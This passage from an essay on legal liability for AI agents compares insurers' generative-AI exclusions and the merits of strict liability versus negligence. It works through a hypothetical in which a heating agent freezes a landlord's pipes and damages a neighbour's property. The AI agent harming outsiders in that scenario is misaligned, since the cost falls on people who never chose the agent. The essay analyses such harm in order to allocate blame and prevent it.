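The neighbour would normally expect the landlord's insurer to pay, but that has become less certain. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover from general business liability policies for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. The insurance group W. R. Berkley drafted an even wider exclusion, for any use of AI, to go in some of its policies for company directors and professional services.

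If the landlord's policy has the Verisk exclusion and the heating agent runs on a language model, the insurer can refuse the $20,000 claim. A large landlord could still pay it. A small landlord might have few assets beyond a mortgaged flat, so the neighbour could win in court and collect little. A small landlord also has less reason to be careful, because bankruptcy limits how much it can lose. Neither California's act nor Ferguson's view of agents as tools solves either problem.

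Insurers have some reason for caution. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 landlords, each with a 1% chance a year of a $20,000 loss. If the losses are independent, it can expect to pay about 100 claims a year, or $2 million in total, with little variation from year to year. If all the landlords use the same model and one faulty update could freeze all their pipes, the average may still be $2 million, but the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of paying $200 million. It also has little claims history to help it estimate that 1%.

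Excluding AI from cover leaves claims unpaid and also removes an insurer's reason to require precautions. An insurer that covers agents has reason to require delayed deletion, separate backups or a minimum temperature, and it can check for them before anything goes wrong. Legislators could require insurance for agents that can do serious physical damage, as they do for cars. That would protect victims, but it would also amount to a ban if no insurer offered the cover at a reasonable price.

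### Strict liability or negligence

On paper, both rules produce the same level of care. Let *x* be what a developer spends on precautions for each task, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level, and *H* the harm an accident does. The best level of precaution minimises the total cost

$$x + p(x)H.$$

Under strict liability, the developer pays for both its precautions and any harm, so it chooses the level of precaution that minimizes the expected total cost. Under negligence, a developer that meets the court's standard of care pays only for its precautions. If the court set that standard at the same level, the developer would choose that level too, since spending less would make it liable for the harm.

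Negligence and strict liability differ in who pays for the accidents that reasonable precautions don't prevent. Herbosch (2025) observes in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI decisions, like human ones, are inherently imperfect, so wider use inevitably brings some harm. Suppose that after every reasonable precaution, one task in 100,000 still does $20,000 of damage to a stranger, or 20 cents a task on average. If the developer makes a profit of 10 cents a task, a negligence rule lets it keep selling even though strangers lose twice that. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the damage and loses 10 cents a task, so it has to raise its price, find a better safeguard or stop selling.

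Stopping is sometimes the wrong result. If the service is worth 50 cents a task to people who don't pay for it, society loses more from the shutdown than it saves in damage. This is the best argument that strict liability would harm innovation, though it applies only when the developer can't charge enough to cover the harm. A single large claim could also ruin a small developer, even if its product does more good than harm. Under negligence, the developer could protect itself by meeting a standard, if courts or regulators had set one.

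The calculation also assumes that courts can tell how much care was reasonable. They can judge a failure to set a minimum temperature, but they would struggle to decide whether another month of safety training would have made a model less likely to turn off the heating. According to Lawfare, AI is so opaque and complex that people other than its developers can hardly detect or fix defects. Strict liability leaves the decision about how much care to take to the developer, who knows the most about the model and pays if that decision is wrong.

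However, making the developer pay for everything would give the deployer less reason to be careful. Lawfare gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI tool knowing its error rate, and argues that holding only the developer accountable makes little sense. A landlord who disables a safety setting is in a similar position. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report from an American advocacy group, calls for more research on combining approaches to liability.

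Strict liability is clearly better for victims when the liable party can pay. The neighbour with the ruined furniture did not choose the agent, had no contract with anyone involved and could not have prevented the damage. That is a good reason to make developers strictly liable for physical harm to outsiders and let them recover part of the cost from careless deployers. The argument is weaker for financial losses between businesses, because they can negotiate over the risk or insure against it. However, a firm as small as PocketOS may have little power to change a cloud provider's standard terms.
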